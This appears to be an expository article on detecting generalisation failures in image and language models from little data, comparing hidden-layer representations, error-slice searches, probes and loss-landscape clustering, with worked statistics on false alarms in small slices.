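# Finding generalisation failures in deep networks from little data by comparing hidden layers

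## What a generalisation failure is and what it costs to find one

An algorithm trains a deep neural network by adjusting millions of internal numbers until the network answers a large set of examples correctly. Developers then test the network on examples they held back. These are usually in-distribution, meaning they come from the same source as the training data. Out-of-distribution data differ from the training data in some systematic way, such as coming from another country or another camera. A generalisation failure is a marked drop in performance on out-of-distribution data despite good scores on the in-distribution test.

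The usual way to find a generalisation failure is to build a large test set for each suspected weakness. Some researchers have tried to use less data by comparing a network's hidden layers, the stages of computation between its input and its output. They don't share a single method or a name for what they do, so it makes sense to treat the subject as a group of related experiments.

### Cows on grass

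Suppose a classifier has to tell cows from camels, and in the training photographs most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. A green background then predicts "cow" almost as well as the animal's shape does. If the held-out test photographs have the same backgrounds, they can't distinguish a network that recognises cows from one that recognises grass, but a photograph of a cow on a beach can. The example goes back to *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), in which recognition systems handled cows on alpine pastures well but missed or misclassified cows on a beach. Grass is a spurious feature here, meaning a property of the input that goes with the right answer in training but not in general.

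A network may rely on the background even when the animal is easy to make out. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, tested this kind of failure with handwritten digits. They sorted the digits into two classes and attached one extra number to each image to stand in for background colour. The digit alone was enough to classify every image correctly. They varied how often the colour agreed with the class in training, from half the time to always, and reversed the link in the test. The more often the colour agreed with the class in training, the worse the classifier did on the reversed test.

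Waterbirds, a standard benchmark made by pasting birds onto photographs of water or land, shows the size of the effect in a real image network. Its training set has 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, but only 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, trained a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on the full set. It scored 93.6% overall and 74.9% on the worst of the four groups. When they left out the 240 mismatched birds, the scores fell to 68.4% and 33.4%. Guessing between two classes would score about 50%, so the background was misleading the network.

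The drop can be even larger outside the laboratory. *WildIng* (Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo, 2026) reports on a version of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, adapted to African pictures from camera traps, which ecologists use to count wildlife. Its accuracy was 84.77% on African images and 16.17% on American ones. Lighting and the mix of species also change between continents, so the background accounts for only part of that gap.

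### Hidden layers as tables of numbers

Each hidden layer takes the numbers from the stage before it and computes new ones. For a single input, a layer with d units produces d numbers, and this vector, written h, is the input's representation at that layer. Passing n inputs through the network and stacking their representations gives a table H with n rows and d columns:

H = [h₁, h₂, …, hₙ]ᵀ, one row per input, one column per unit.

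Recording the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50, which has 2,048 units, for a thousand photographs gives a 1,000-by-2,048 table, with one row per photograph. Some networks produce several vectors per image, so the experimenter has to pick one or average them to get a single row. One common version of CLIP, for example, cuts each image into a 14-by-14 grid and keeps a vector for each patch and one for the whole image.

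Researchers look at such tables because a model's answers don't always show how it reached them. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that two models may behave identically while one relies on sound computation and the other on a brittle shortcut. If the shortcut leaves a trace in H, familiar inputs might be enough to expose it. Researchers have used two kinds of comparison to test whether it leaves a usable trace.

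One comparison is between a failing model and a performing model on the same inputs. Their in-distribution scores are similar, but the failing model does badly on out-of-distribution data and the performing model does well. Such differences can arise by accident. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 ResNet-50s that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. On the ordinary test of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they averaged 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On heavily pixelated copies of the same photographs, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, about twenty times as large. Similarly, two models for detecting eye disease from medical images, alike except for their random starting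 values in the last stage of training, gave almost equally reliable probabilities on four familiar types of camera but visibly different ones on a fifth.

Comparing networks trained from different random seeds can reveal only weaknesses that vary from one seed to another. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in varied settings, the 50 networks averaged 25.9% with a standard deviation of only 0.2 points. They all failed by nearly the same amount, so there was no successful network to compare with a failing one.

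The two tables have the same inputs as rows, but their columns do not correspond. Unit 7 in one network has no particular connection with unit 7 in the other, and the networks may have different widths. A researcher can still check, without labels, whether inputs that are close together in one table are also close together in the other, but somebody must already know which model fails.

The other comparison uses one model and splits the rows of a single table into inputs the model got right and inputs it got wrong. Here the columns match, so we can look for units, or combinations of units, that differ between the two groups. This requires a correct label for every input, to identify which answers were wrong. It also requires enough errors, and a model that is 98% accurate makes only about 20 mistakes on 1,000 labelled examples.

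### The linear probe and the sparse autoencoder

The simplest way to look for a difference between groups of rows is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on representations to predict some property. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced probes as a way of studying what individual layers contribute, and found that the classes become easier to separate linearly from one layer to the next. For a yes-or-no property the probe computes

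p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here w holds one weight for each unit, w·h is the weighted sum of the representation's entries, and b is a constant. The sigmoid converts w·h + b into a probability p between 0 and 1, so 0 becomes 0.5 and 2 becomes about 0.88. Training adjusts only w and b, not the network, so that p is high for examples with the property and low for the rest. If the property is "the model's answer is wrong", p estimates the chance of an error on a new input.

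Probes take little compute to train, but they can easily mislead, especially when data are scarce. A probe on d units has d + 1 adjustable numbers, and with d + 1 or fewer training examples it can almost always fit any labels, even random ones. A probe that perfectly separates 200 errors from 200 correct answers using 2,048 units therefore proves nothing unless it also works on examples outside its training set. A probe may also detect something that merely accompanies its intended target in the training data, and more examples of the same sort do not fix this. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model and training data in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A unit that responds to doctors then also responds to men, and one cannot tell from those data which it represents. Similarly, a probe for "cow" trained on cows in meadows may detect grass instead.

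A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a representation as a small number of active features, many of which people can interpret. It converts a vector of N numbers into a longer list of M features (M > N), then rebuilds the original vector from that list. Training rewards accurate rebuilding while forcing most features to zero for any one input, so a photograph might be represented by "grass", "horns" and a few other features instead of 2,048 unlabelled numbers. A researcher can then check which features appear unusually often among the errors. The features learned depend partly on the random seed. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), retraining with another seed reproduced 91.8% of the features in a list of 512, but only 54.5% in a list of 32,768. They also depend on the training inputs. Lee and colleagues cite a case where a feature for refusing requests, found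 in chat data, did not carry over to ordinary web text.

### The parts of a data budget

"Little data" can mean several things, and a method that is frugal in one respect may be extravagant in another. A data budget covers everything a method needs by way of data:

- unlabelled familiar inputs, which are in-distribution examples without their answers and usually the cheapest item;
- labelled familiar inputs, which come with the right answer and sometimes with a further label, such as the type of background;
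- labelled examples from the new domain, often the scarcest item and the one most methods try to save on;
- models of known quality, whose success or failure on the new domain somebody has already measured;
- the data used to train helper models, including probes, sparse autoencoders and any ready-made model brought in from outside.

Methods that need less of one resource tend to need more of another, or to be less accurate. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) needs no background labels. It applies a fixed disturbance to the inputs of a fully trained model and records which predictions flip, because examples that break the spurious pattern flip far more often. This takes two runs of the network per training example. Rebalancing the training data with the examples it found raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, five points below the 85.8% reached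 with true group labels.

Roder and Schweighofer saved effort in a different way. One person spent just over four hours marking where the bird was in 287 images. A helper network trained on those images then separated birds from backgrounds throughout the training set, so that the two could be recombined at random. The resulting classifier reached 92.2% accuracy on its worst group, even though the original training images included no mismatched birds. That is an impressive result for four hours' work, but the method also relied on a ready-made model to fill in the backgrounds. Its developers tuned it partly by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires group labels and mismatched birds.

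A ready-made helper model may have been trained on an enormous amount of data that goes uncounted, and it can still have the weakness it is meant to find. CLIP was trained on 400 million image-text pairs, according to *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022), and still recognised only 70.1% of waterbirds on land, compared with 88.3% on water.

Very small samples from the new domain bring a different risk, which is that a model can score well by luck. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a search over many settings with only two validation examples from a minority group, where the winning model may have got both right by chance. A model that guesses between two classes gets both right one time in four, so about five out of twenty such models would do so.

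Somebody must already have collected and labelled data from the new domain to know that one network fails there and another performs well. That effort can still be worthwhile if these models of known quality then help to judge many new ones.

### Why a curated test is expensive

People build curated test sets to expose a particular weakness. A well-known example is HANS, which tests whether language models judge that one sentence follows from another merely because the two share words. The work starts before any labelling, because somebody has to guess the weakness. For example, people have to suspect that backgrounds matter before they think to photograph cows on beaches. Lee and colleagues observe that researchers often discover such flaws by chance or intuition.

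Once researchers have guessed where a model might fail, they still have to write examples to test the guess. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, had specialists alter existing test questions slightly, usually so that the right answer changed. For most of their ten datasets, each example took one to three minutes, or 17 to 50 hours per thousand. For grammatical analysis of sentences, each took 15 minutes, which would come to 250 hours per thousand, and they made 150. The altered questions did expose weaknesses. On one reading-comprehension dataset, a model's score fell by 15.1 points, while people's fell by 6.8. But a model that passes such a test may still fail on a variation nobody wrote.

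Image tests can take more work. For ObjectNet, crowd workers took 50,000 photographs of objects in 313 categories, against varied backgrounds and from varied angles, according to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022).

Even a carefully built test set may fail to isolate the weakness it was meant to test. CounterAnimal, described in *SwordBench* (2026), contains hand-filtered photographs of 45 kinds of animal, divided by whether the background is usual or unusual, such as polar bears on grass. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) masked parts of each image to see which regions drove CLIP's answers. CLIP's error rate was 32.1% with usual backgrounds and 46.6% with unusual ones, yet the proportion they could trace to the background was almost the same, 6.23% and 7.26%. Confusion between similar animals, such as jaguars and cheetahs, was far more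 common. This diagnosis depends on their masking method, but it is a serious objection to attributing the whole gap to backgrounds. Their replacement test varies one factor at a time and needed 396,000 images, most of them synthetic. On its new backgrounds, CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.78 points on average, with drops of more than 50 points for some classes and hardly any for others.

A search can start from a model's mistakes instead of a guess, as Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) showed in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*. They gave the language-and-vision model GPT-4o 55,911 labelled questions about images, and it got 11,225 wrong. GPT-4o then picked out 1,717 errors that a spurious feature might explain, and human reviewers accepted 194 of these. For each accepted error, the team generated images with and without the suspect feature, and kept the case only if at least one of three models did at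 least 30 points worse with the feature present. That left 124 confirmed spurious correlations, about one for every 450 labelled questions.

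## Searching a large labelled dataset for groups of errors

Researchers can group a model's mistakes by the inputs' representations instead of having reviewers go through them one by one, because similar inputs tend to have similar representations. If a model errs on many of the inputs in one region of the representation space, those errors may share a cause.

An error slice is a group of inputs that share a recognisable property and on which the model errs unusually often, such as faces photographed from the side. Researchers usually find error slices by running the model on a validation set, meaning labelled examples kept out of training, and searching a representation space for regions where errors cluster. This is the established approach, so a method that needs less labelled data has to be measured against it. The search can only find weaknesses that show up in the validation set, so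 predicting failures in a new domain means relying on groups that may be rare in that set but common in the domain. For example, if a model errs on most of the few old women in the set, it will probably do badly wherever old women are common.

### A direction that separates errors from correct answers

Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) used this example in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*. They trained a ResNet-18, a smaller version of the ResNet-50, to classify celebrity photographs from the CelebA dataset as old or young. Their training set had 24,812 each of old men and young women, but only 6,203 each of old women and young men, which made sex a spurious feature for age. In the test, the classifier was right about 90.4% of old men and 91.5% of young women, but only 54.2% of old women and 56.8% of young men.

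To find this weakness without using the sex labels in the search, they ran the classifier on 7,180 validation faces and marked each answer as correct (y = +1) or wrong (y = −1). They then passed the same faces through CLIP and rescaled each representation to length 1, which gave one vector x per face. For each class, they trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), a type of linear probe, to separate the correct answers from the wrong ones. Training an SVM means choosing the weights w and the constant b that minimise

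½‖w‖² + C · Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)).

The sum penalises faces that lie on the wrong side of the boundary w·x + b = 0, or too close to it. The first term keeps the weights small, which leaves a wide margin around the boundary, and C sets the balance between the two terms. The team gave errors extra weight because they are rarer than correct answers. The aim is to learn what the failures have in common, whereas other researchers train probes to predict individual failures.

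The vector w is perpendicular to the boundary, so it points, in CLIP's space, from likely errors to likely correct answers. The score h(x) = w·x + b measures how far along this direction a face lies. Among faces labelled old, those with the lowest scores were all women and those with the highest were all men.

Like any probe, an SVM needs testing on examples outside its training set, so the team trained each one on half of the validation faces and tested it on the other half. They scored it by averaging its accuracy on the network's errors with its accuracy on the network's correct answers. A score near 50% means there is no consistent pattern in the errors. The score rose as they made the imbalance in the network's training set stronger.

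CLIP represents text in the same space as images, which made it possible to caption the direction automatically. The team combined a few adjectives and nouns with a list of facial features to make nearly 300 captions. From each caption's representation c they subtracted that of a generic caption r, "a photo of a person", and rescaled the difference:

d = (c − r) / ‖c − r‖.

The method described the errors using the caption whose d had the lowest score. For faces labelled old, this was "a photo of a young woman who has an oval face". The caption has the correct sex but the wrong age, since everyone in the class was old. The method can also choose only from the captions on its list, so someone had to think of including "woman" beforehand.

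The search worked well. Old women and young men made up 33% of the faces but 89% of those that the SVMs flagged as errors. It helped that the validation set had equal numbers from all four groups, but building such a set requires knowing everyone's age and sex. Jain and colleagues therefore repeated the search on a validation set as unbalanced as the training data. They still found the pattern, although having fewer examples from the rare groups made the errors harder to pick out.

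They also planted weaknesses in CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 20 broad categories of five classes each. They removed 75% of the training images of one class in every category, such as beavers among the aquatic mammals. The search used 10,000 validation images, 500 per category. The caption for the depleted class came first out of five in 80% of the categories, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

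Chest X-rays provided a test without a planted weakness. When patients are too ill to stand, radiographers usually take the picture from the front instead of from behind. Among images without fluid around the lungs, pictures from the front made up 38% of the total, 55% of the classifier's errors and 60% of the images the SVM flagged. The classifier may therefore have been using the patient's position as a sign of illness. But the SVM flagged 28% of the images when only 13% were errors, so its flags are more informative about groups than about individual patients.

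This kind of search is harder with an accurate model because there are fewer errors to find. On CIFAR-10, a similar dataset with ten classes, a ResNet-18 reached 93% accuracy, which leaves about 70 errors per class in a validation set of 10,000. To get more errors to study, the team ran most of their CIFAR-10 experiments on a weaker classifier trained on a fifth of the data. For ImageNet, they set aside a fifth of the original dataset, about 256,000 labelled images.

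### Choosing the representation to search

When Jain and colleagues trained the SVM on the failing model's own last hidden layer, the SVM's ranking closely followed the classifier's confidence. They suggest that a network which fits its training data perfectly may have memorised the few old women it saw, and so represents new ones differently. The SVM also marked every training face as correct, so it could not be used to pick out training examples to emphasise.

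There is also a geometric reason to expect this. The final step of such a classifier is a linear boundary between old and young in the last hidden layer. Among the faces labelled old, the errors are those on the "young" side, so an SVM can separate errors from correct answers by copying that boundary, which reveals nothing new.

Representations from Inception, another image network trained on ImageNet, worked almost as well as CLIP's. The main advantage therefore seems to come from using a network that did not learn from the same training set as the failing model, while CLIP's link to language also provides captions. However, a CLIP representation describes only the photograph, so the search's only information about the failing model is which photographs it got right or wrong. When the team used captions found with a ResNet-18 to select hard ImageNet photographs, a ResNet-50 and a network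 of a quite different design also did badly on them. This is useful for auditing several models, but it doesn't explain how any of them reached its answers.

A search of the model's own last layer can still work if it looks for a compact region instead of a boundary. d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, place a soft-edged sphere in that layer and move it to where the model does worst. Each input i has a representation xᵢ and a loss ℓᵢ, a number that is larger the more wrong the model's answer is. For a sphere with centre μ, the weight of the input is

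kᵢ = max(1 − τ‖xᵢ − μ‖², 0),

so an input at the centre counts fully and one beyond the edge not at all. The number τ controls how narrow the sphere is. The search adjusts μ and τ to make the weighted average loss, Σkᵢℓᵢ / Σkᵢ, as large as possible, while keeping Σkᵢ above a minimum size S. Without that minimum, the sphere would shrink onto one or two terrible errors. The team settled on 2% of the dataset for images and 5% for other data, because much smaller groups showed no common theme and much larger ones mixed several.

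Their most telling result came from 20,000 Amazon reviews and a small language model that sorts reviews into positive and negative. The first region they found contained Spanish reviews, which the model consistently classified as negative because it had been trained only on English. The model's hidden layer was enough to reveal these out-of-distribution reviews in an ordinary dataset. Looking at the worst individual errors would not have revealed them, because almost all of those were mislabelled reviews.

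A third option is to use a second network whose individual units are easier to interpret. In *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020) used a robust network to examine a standard ResNet-50. The robust network had been trained on images altered slightly to cause as many errors as possible. They recorded its last hidden layer and kept the 20 units that carried the most information about the standard network's errors in a given class. A decision tree with at most three levels of yes-or-no questions then split the images into groups by how strongly those units responded.

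The standard network misclassified 30.9% of purses. Among the purse images where the activation of a unit that seemed to respond to buckles was below a certain level, the error rate was 41.8%, and these images accounted for 64% of all the purse errors. Singla and colleagues searched the ImageNet training set because it has about 1,300 images per class, while the validation set has 50. At the same error rate, the training set gives about 400 purse errors and the validation set about 15. This worked only because the network still made mistakes on its training images, unlike the classifier of old and young faces.

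People still have to work out what each unit means. In a trial, 14 machine-learning practitioners each looked at two classes. Ten could describe the relevant features in both classes and four in only one, sometimes because a single unit responded to several things, such as sky and wires.

### Newer searches and richer labels

A group of errors is easier to understand if its members resemble each other, and later work has tried to measure this directly. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, link every image to its ten nearest neighbours in CLIP's space. The compactness of a group is the number of links between its members divided by the number of members. If each image in a group has eight of its ten nearest neighbours inside the group, the compactness is 8. Their search gives each image a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and maximises

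Σᵢ wᵢℓᵢ + λ · Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ,

where qᵢⱼ is 1 if image j is among the ten nearest neighbours of image i and 0 otherwise. The first term favours errors, the second favours compact groups, and λ sets the balance. A cap on the total weight keeps the group small.

They applied this to a ResNet-50 that recognises blond hair in CelebA, using 19,867 validation faces, of which 3,056 were blond. The network correctly classified 76.4% of blond people in the test set but only 33.8% of those in the slice, and the sample of faces they drew from the slice showed only men. They then retrained the network with extra images that matched the slices they found. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 37.8% to 59.8%, but only to 42.4% when they added the same number of random images instead.

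Yu and colleagues also ran their method on 886 prepared cases in which the faulty group was known. On average, 47% to 61% of the ten images it ranked highest belonged to the faulty group, depending on the type of fault. The figure was 36% to 53% for Domino, a 2022 method that clusters images by both content and error, and 29% to 43% for the Spotlight. All the methods searched CLIP's space, so the comparison did not test the Spotlight's use of a model's own layer.

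*HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) searches for groups of errors using words instead of a representation space. GPT-4, OpenAI's language-and-vision model, proposes attributes that might cause errors, such as an animal's colour or how cluttered the background is, and then tags every image. A program goes through combinations of up to three tags, drops those with fewer than ten images, and reports a combination as an error slice if the model being tested scores at least 20 percentage points below its average on it. The tags describe each slice, so no separate step is needed to do so. On 4,250 photographs of five kinds of bear, including teddy bears, the program reported 1,086 error slices for a ResNet-18. On 7,057 pictures of people, it reported 11,357 slices, more than the number of pictures, for the smallest of several models that locate body parts.

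Many of these slices overlap, and Chen and colleagues do not regard them as separate faults. They also found that different models often fail on the same slices. The worst tenth of slices overlapped by 86% on average among four models that detect cars and pedestrians, but by only 31% among three bear classifiers. It would therefore be hard to find a failing model and a performing one to compare on the street scenes, as with the 50 networks that all did badly on ObjectNet.

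The newest of these methods returns to the model's own hidden layers, but requires a special kind of model. A concept bottleneck model first estimates whether the input has each of a list of properties, such as a hooked beak, and then predicts the class from those estimates alone. In such a model one can trace an error to the properties behind it. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, start with the misclassified validation images and score each property i by

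Tᵢ = (1 − pᵢ) · D(ŷ with i absent ‖ ŷ) + pᵢ · D(ŷ with i present ‖ ŷ).

Here pᵢ is the model's estimate that the property is present, ŷ is its prediction for the class, and D measures how much the prediction changes when the researchers overwrite the estimate. They keep the highest-scoring properties for each class and cluster the errors by the model's estimates of those properties. They then name each cluster after the properties that most affect which images belong to it.

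On Waterbirds, 83% of the ten most typical images in CB-SLICE's best-matching cluster belonged to a known faulty group, compared with 62% for Domino, 25% for HiBug2 and none for Spotlight. The comparison is uneven because CB-SLICE also uses the true property labels of the validation images to form its clusters. Those labels revealed a link between errors and bird size, which the usual account of Waterbirds leaves out. In one cluster, the model had mistaken landbirds for waterbirds after wrongly judging them to be medium-sized, and about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data are waterbirds. The model classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly, so the background alone didn't decide which ones it got wrong.

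The table shows how many labelled examples each of the six teams used and what else they needed.

| Source | What they searched | Labelled examples | Further requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | CLIP representations | 7,180 faces; about 256,000 ImageNet images | list of possible captions |
| d'Eon and colleagues | the model's last hidden layer | 50,000 ImageNet images; 20,000 reviews | people to spot the common theme |
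| Singla and colleagues | a robust network's last hidden layer | about 1,300 images per class | people to interpret the units |
| Yu and colleagues | CLIP representations | 19,867 faces | people to spot the common theme |
| Chen and colleagues | tags from GPT-4 | 4,250 bears; 7,057 pictures of people; 2,481 street scenes | a full set of tags for every image |
| Konforti and colleagues | estimates of named properties | a share of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images | 112 bird-part labels and a background label per image |

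### False alarms in small slices

With less data, a search may still return slices, but many of them will be accidents. Suppose a model has a true error rate of 10% on every kind of input, so that it has no special weakness at all. Somebody labels 4,000 inputs and divides them into 200 slices of 20. Each slice should contain two errors on average, but some will contain more by chance. The probability that a slice contains five or more is

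P(X ≥ 5) = 1 − Σₖ₌₀⁴ C(20, k) · 0.1ᵏ · 0.9²⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.043,

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 20 inputs are errors. Multiplying by 200 gives 8.6, so about nine harmless slices will show an error rate of 25% or more. If a program also captions them, all nine will come with a description that sounds like a diagnosis.

A stricter threshold removes the false alarms but also hides real weaknesses. To have less than a 5% chance of any false alarm among the 200 slices, the searcher has to ignore every slice with fewer than nine errors out of 20. A slice with a true error rate of 30%, three times the average, reaches nine errors only about 11% of the time. With 100 inputs per slice, the threshold is 23 errors, and the same weak slice reaches it about 95% of the time. But that requires 20,000 labelled inputs, roughly the size of the CelebA validation set.

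This is a concern for HiBug2, which accepts slices of only ten images. Before any repairs, the bear classifier had an accuracy of 78%, so a slice of ten counts as faulty if it contains five or more errors. A slice of that size that is no more error-prone than average will do so by chance about 4.8% of the time. Chen and colleagues argue that a few wrong tags would not change a slice's average. That is true of large slices, but in a slice of ten each image is worth ten percentage points, so two misplaced errors can account for the whole 20-point gap. Some of the slices must reflect real weaknesses, because adding 500 training images chosen with their help raised accuracy to 83.9%, compared with 81.7% for 500 random ones, but we can't tell from this how many of the 1,086 do.

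One remedy is to check each suspicious slice on fresh examples. If the searcher labels another 20 inputs for each of the nine false alarms, the chance that any of the nine slices will show five errors again is only about one in three. This takes little work if new examples of the right kind are easy to find. For a rare group they usually aren't, and the searcher may have to label many ordinary inputs to get 20 useful ones.

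Another remedy is to test fewer slices. Rauba, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Aware Testing*, point out that every slice a program examines is a separate statistical test. A program that looks for weaknesses in a model for diagnosing prostate cancer, for example, may add to the number of tests by examining groups defined by eye colour or patient number, which have no medical meaning. In the paper's experiments, false alarms and missed failures were both very common with existing search methods.

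The system gives a language model a description of the data and the task, and the language model proposes a short list of groups on which the model being tested is likely to fail, with reasons. The system then turns each suggestion into a rule and tests it on the labelled data. For one healthcare dataset, the language model suggested elderly patients, patients with several illnesses and patients whose doctors had chosen not to treat them aggressively. The tested model's accuracy differed from its average by 19.4 percentage points for patients aged 72 or over, and by 20 points for those not treated aggressively. For patients with several illnesses the difference was only 2.7 points, well within what chance would produce, so the system rejected that suggestion.

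In the worked example, if the searcher tests only four slices instead of 200, with 20 inputs in each, six errors are enough to raise the alarm at the same overall risk of a false one. The chance of catching a slice with a 30% error rate then rises from 11% to 58%, with no extra labels per slice. Rauba and colleagues have made it much easier to guess a model's weaknesses, but a short list only helps if the faulty slice is on it. A language model would probably suggest old age for a hospital dataset, but it would be much less likely to suggest purses without buckles.

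## Language models that agree on one test and disagree on another

Comparing a failing model with one that performs well might reveal a weakness that a search for error slices would miss. The clearest test of this idea comes from 100 language models that scored almost identically on one dataset but very differently on another. Several teams have studied these models, so we know a fair amount about how they differ and what it took to find those differences.

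### A test for word-overlap shortcuts

The models perform natural language inference. Given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, a model decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis (implies that it is true), contradicts it, or does neither. MNLI, a standard training set for this task, has 392,702 sentence pairs. In one of them, the premise "You outwitted me" contradicts the hypothesis "You have never outwitted me".

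Word overlap is a spurious feature in MNLI. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) examines training pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. The premise entailed the hypothesis in 2,158 of these pairs and did not in only 261, so a model that answered "entailed" whenever the words overlapped would rarely be wrong on MNLI. About half of the 261 had a negation such as "not" only in the premise, so a model could handle them with a second shortcut.

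They built HANS to catch such models. It targets three shortcuts, in which a model assumes that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words (lexical overlap), any unbroken run of its words (subsequence), or any complete grammatical unit within it (constituent). For each shortcut, they wrote five sentence templates where the shortcut gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They filled in each template 1,000 times with different words, making 30,000 pairs. In one pair, the premise is "The doctor visited the lawyer" and the hypothesis is "The lawyer visited the doctor", which uses the same words but is not entailed by the premise.

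Templates make examples easy to produce, but these templates needed careful design. The nouns and verbs had to make sense in any combination, because otherwise a model could classify a sentence like "The book read the student" as implausible without analysing its grammar. Each verb also had to appear at least 50 times in MNLI in the relevant constructions, so that unfamiliar verbs could not explain a failure.

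People found HANS harder than MNLI. Crowd workers got 76% of a sample right and three linguists got 97%. But the crowd workers did about equally well whether or not the premise entailed the hypothesis. The four models McCoy and colleagues tested got nearly all the entailed pairs right and, in most cases, fewer than 10% of the non-entailed pairs.

### One hundred copies of BERT

BERT is a language model that first learns from a large amount of text and is then fine-tuned, or trained further, on a particular task. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned it on MNLI 100 times. Every run started from the same pretrained BERT, and only the random starting weights of the small classifier on top and the order of the training examples varied.

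All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on 9,815 held-out MNLI pairs, and on average two models gave the same answer to 93.1% of the pairs. They also did well on the HANS pairs where a shortcut gives the right answer. But on the lexical-overlap pairs where the right answer is "not entailed", accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, with a mean of 28%. The table lists the scores for each of the five templates in this category.

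| Template | Example premise | Example hypothesis | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The doctor visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Preposition | The tourist by the manager saw the artists. | The artists saw the manager. | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clause | The actors saw the author who the judge advised. | The author saw the judge. | 9% | 67% | 33% |
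| Conjunction | The doctors saw the athlete and the judge. | The athlete saw the judge. | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive | The student was stopped by the doctor. | The student stopped the doctor. | 0% | 4% | 1% |

The best model scored 55% on the non-entailed overlap pairs, where a model that relied entirely on overlap would score 0%. All 100 models got at least 93% of the entailed overlap pairs right, so the best model averaged at least 74% across the two kinds of pair, compared with 50% for guessing between the two answers HANS accepts.

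The "performing" models perform well only relative to the others. All 100 models failed on passives, and none scored above 14% on the non-entailed subsequence pairs or above 24% on the non-entailed constituent pairs. Comparing the models with each other cannot reveal weaknesses they all share.

HANS may also make the overlap shortcut look stronger than it is. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022), models fine-tuned on MNLI correctly classified 56.2% of the high-overlap, non-entailed pairs from HANS, but 93.6% of such pairs from MNLI. The HANS pairs often depend on grammar that is rare in MNLI, such as the passive voice. Unfamiliar grammar may therefore account for part of the low HANS score, though the score is a generalisation failure either way.

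### Two basins in the loss landscape

McCoy and colleagues suggested that training has many equally good solutions, and that chance decides which one a run reaches. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022), Juneja, Bansal and colleagues examined this possibility by mapping the models' loss landscape. A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can be thought of as the coordinates of a point on a map, with the loss as the height of the ground there. Training moves the model downhill. A basin is a region in which the straight line between any two trained models crosses no ridge.

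To check whether models A and B share a basin, the team mixed their weights,

θ(α) = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B,

moving α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They measured the loss L of each mixture on the same 512 labelled MNLI pairs. The height of the ridge between the two models is

barrier(A, B) = max over α of [L(θ(α)) − (αL(θ_A) + (1 − α)L(θ_B))].

If both models have a loss of 0.5 and the loss peaks at 0.8 halfway along the line between them, the barrier is 0.3. This formula can miss an increase in loss when the loss first drops below its value at both ends and then rises again. The team therefore applied the formula to every segment of the line and took the largest result, which they call the convexity gap.

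Without using HANS, they computed the gap for every pair of models and used a clustering algorithm to divide the models into two groups. They then compared the groups' HANS scores. On the non-entailed overlap pairs, the 88 models in the larger group averaged 30.1% and the 12 in the smaller group averaged 9.6%. Using 256 MNLI pairs instead of 512 produced the same groups. The loss on the training data also predicted the HANS scores, so the method does not need held-out examples.

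An even simpler measure, the straight-line distance between two models' weights, also separated the models strongly and predicted their HANS scores. Anyone who already has the 100 models can compute it without any inputs. The result probably depends on the models having started from the same pretrained BERT, since the weights of unrelated networks don't correspond.

However, the two groups were not quite equal on familiar data. The larger group averaged 84.4% on MNLI and the smaller 83.9%, a gap of 2.5 times the standard deviation within the larger group, so the smaller group may just contain slightly worse models. Juneja and colleagues reply that the groups separate more cleanly on HANS. Every model in the smaller group was at least 1.3 standard deviations below the larger group's mean on the overlap pairs, while on MNLI the closest was only 1 standard deviation below. That difference is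 fairly small. In a second task, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, the groups differed more clearly on the familiar test than on the out-of-distribution one, where their average scores were only 1.2 points apart.

An auditor also cannot tell from a cluster alone whether its models will fail. The models misled by lexical overlap tended to do better than the others on the constituent pairs, so which group counts as failing depends on the test. In a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, one of 48 models stood apart from the rest. It did better than the others on new data, so an auditor who assumed that the outlier was the failing model would have rejected the best one.

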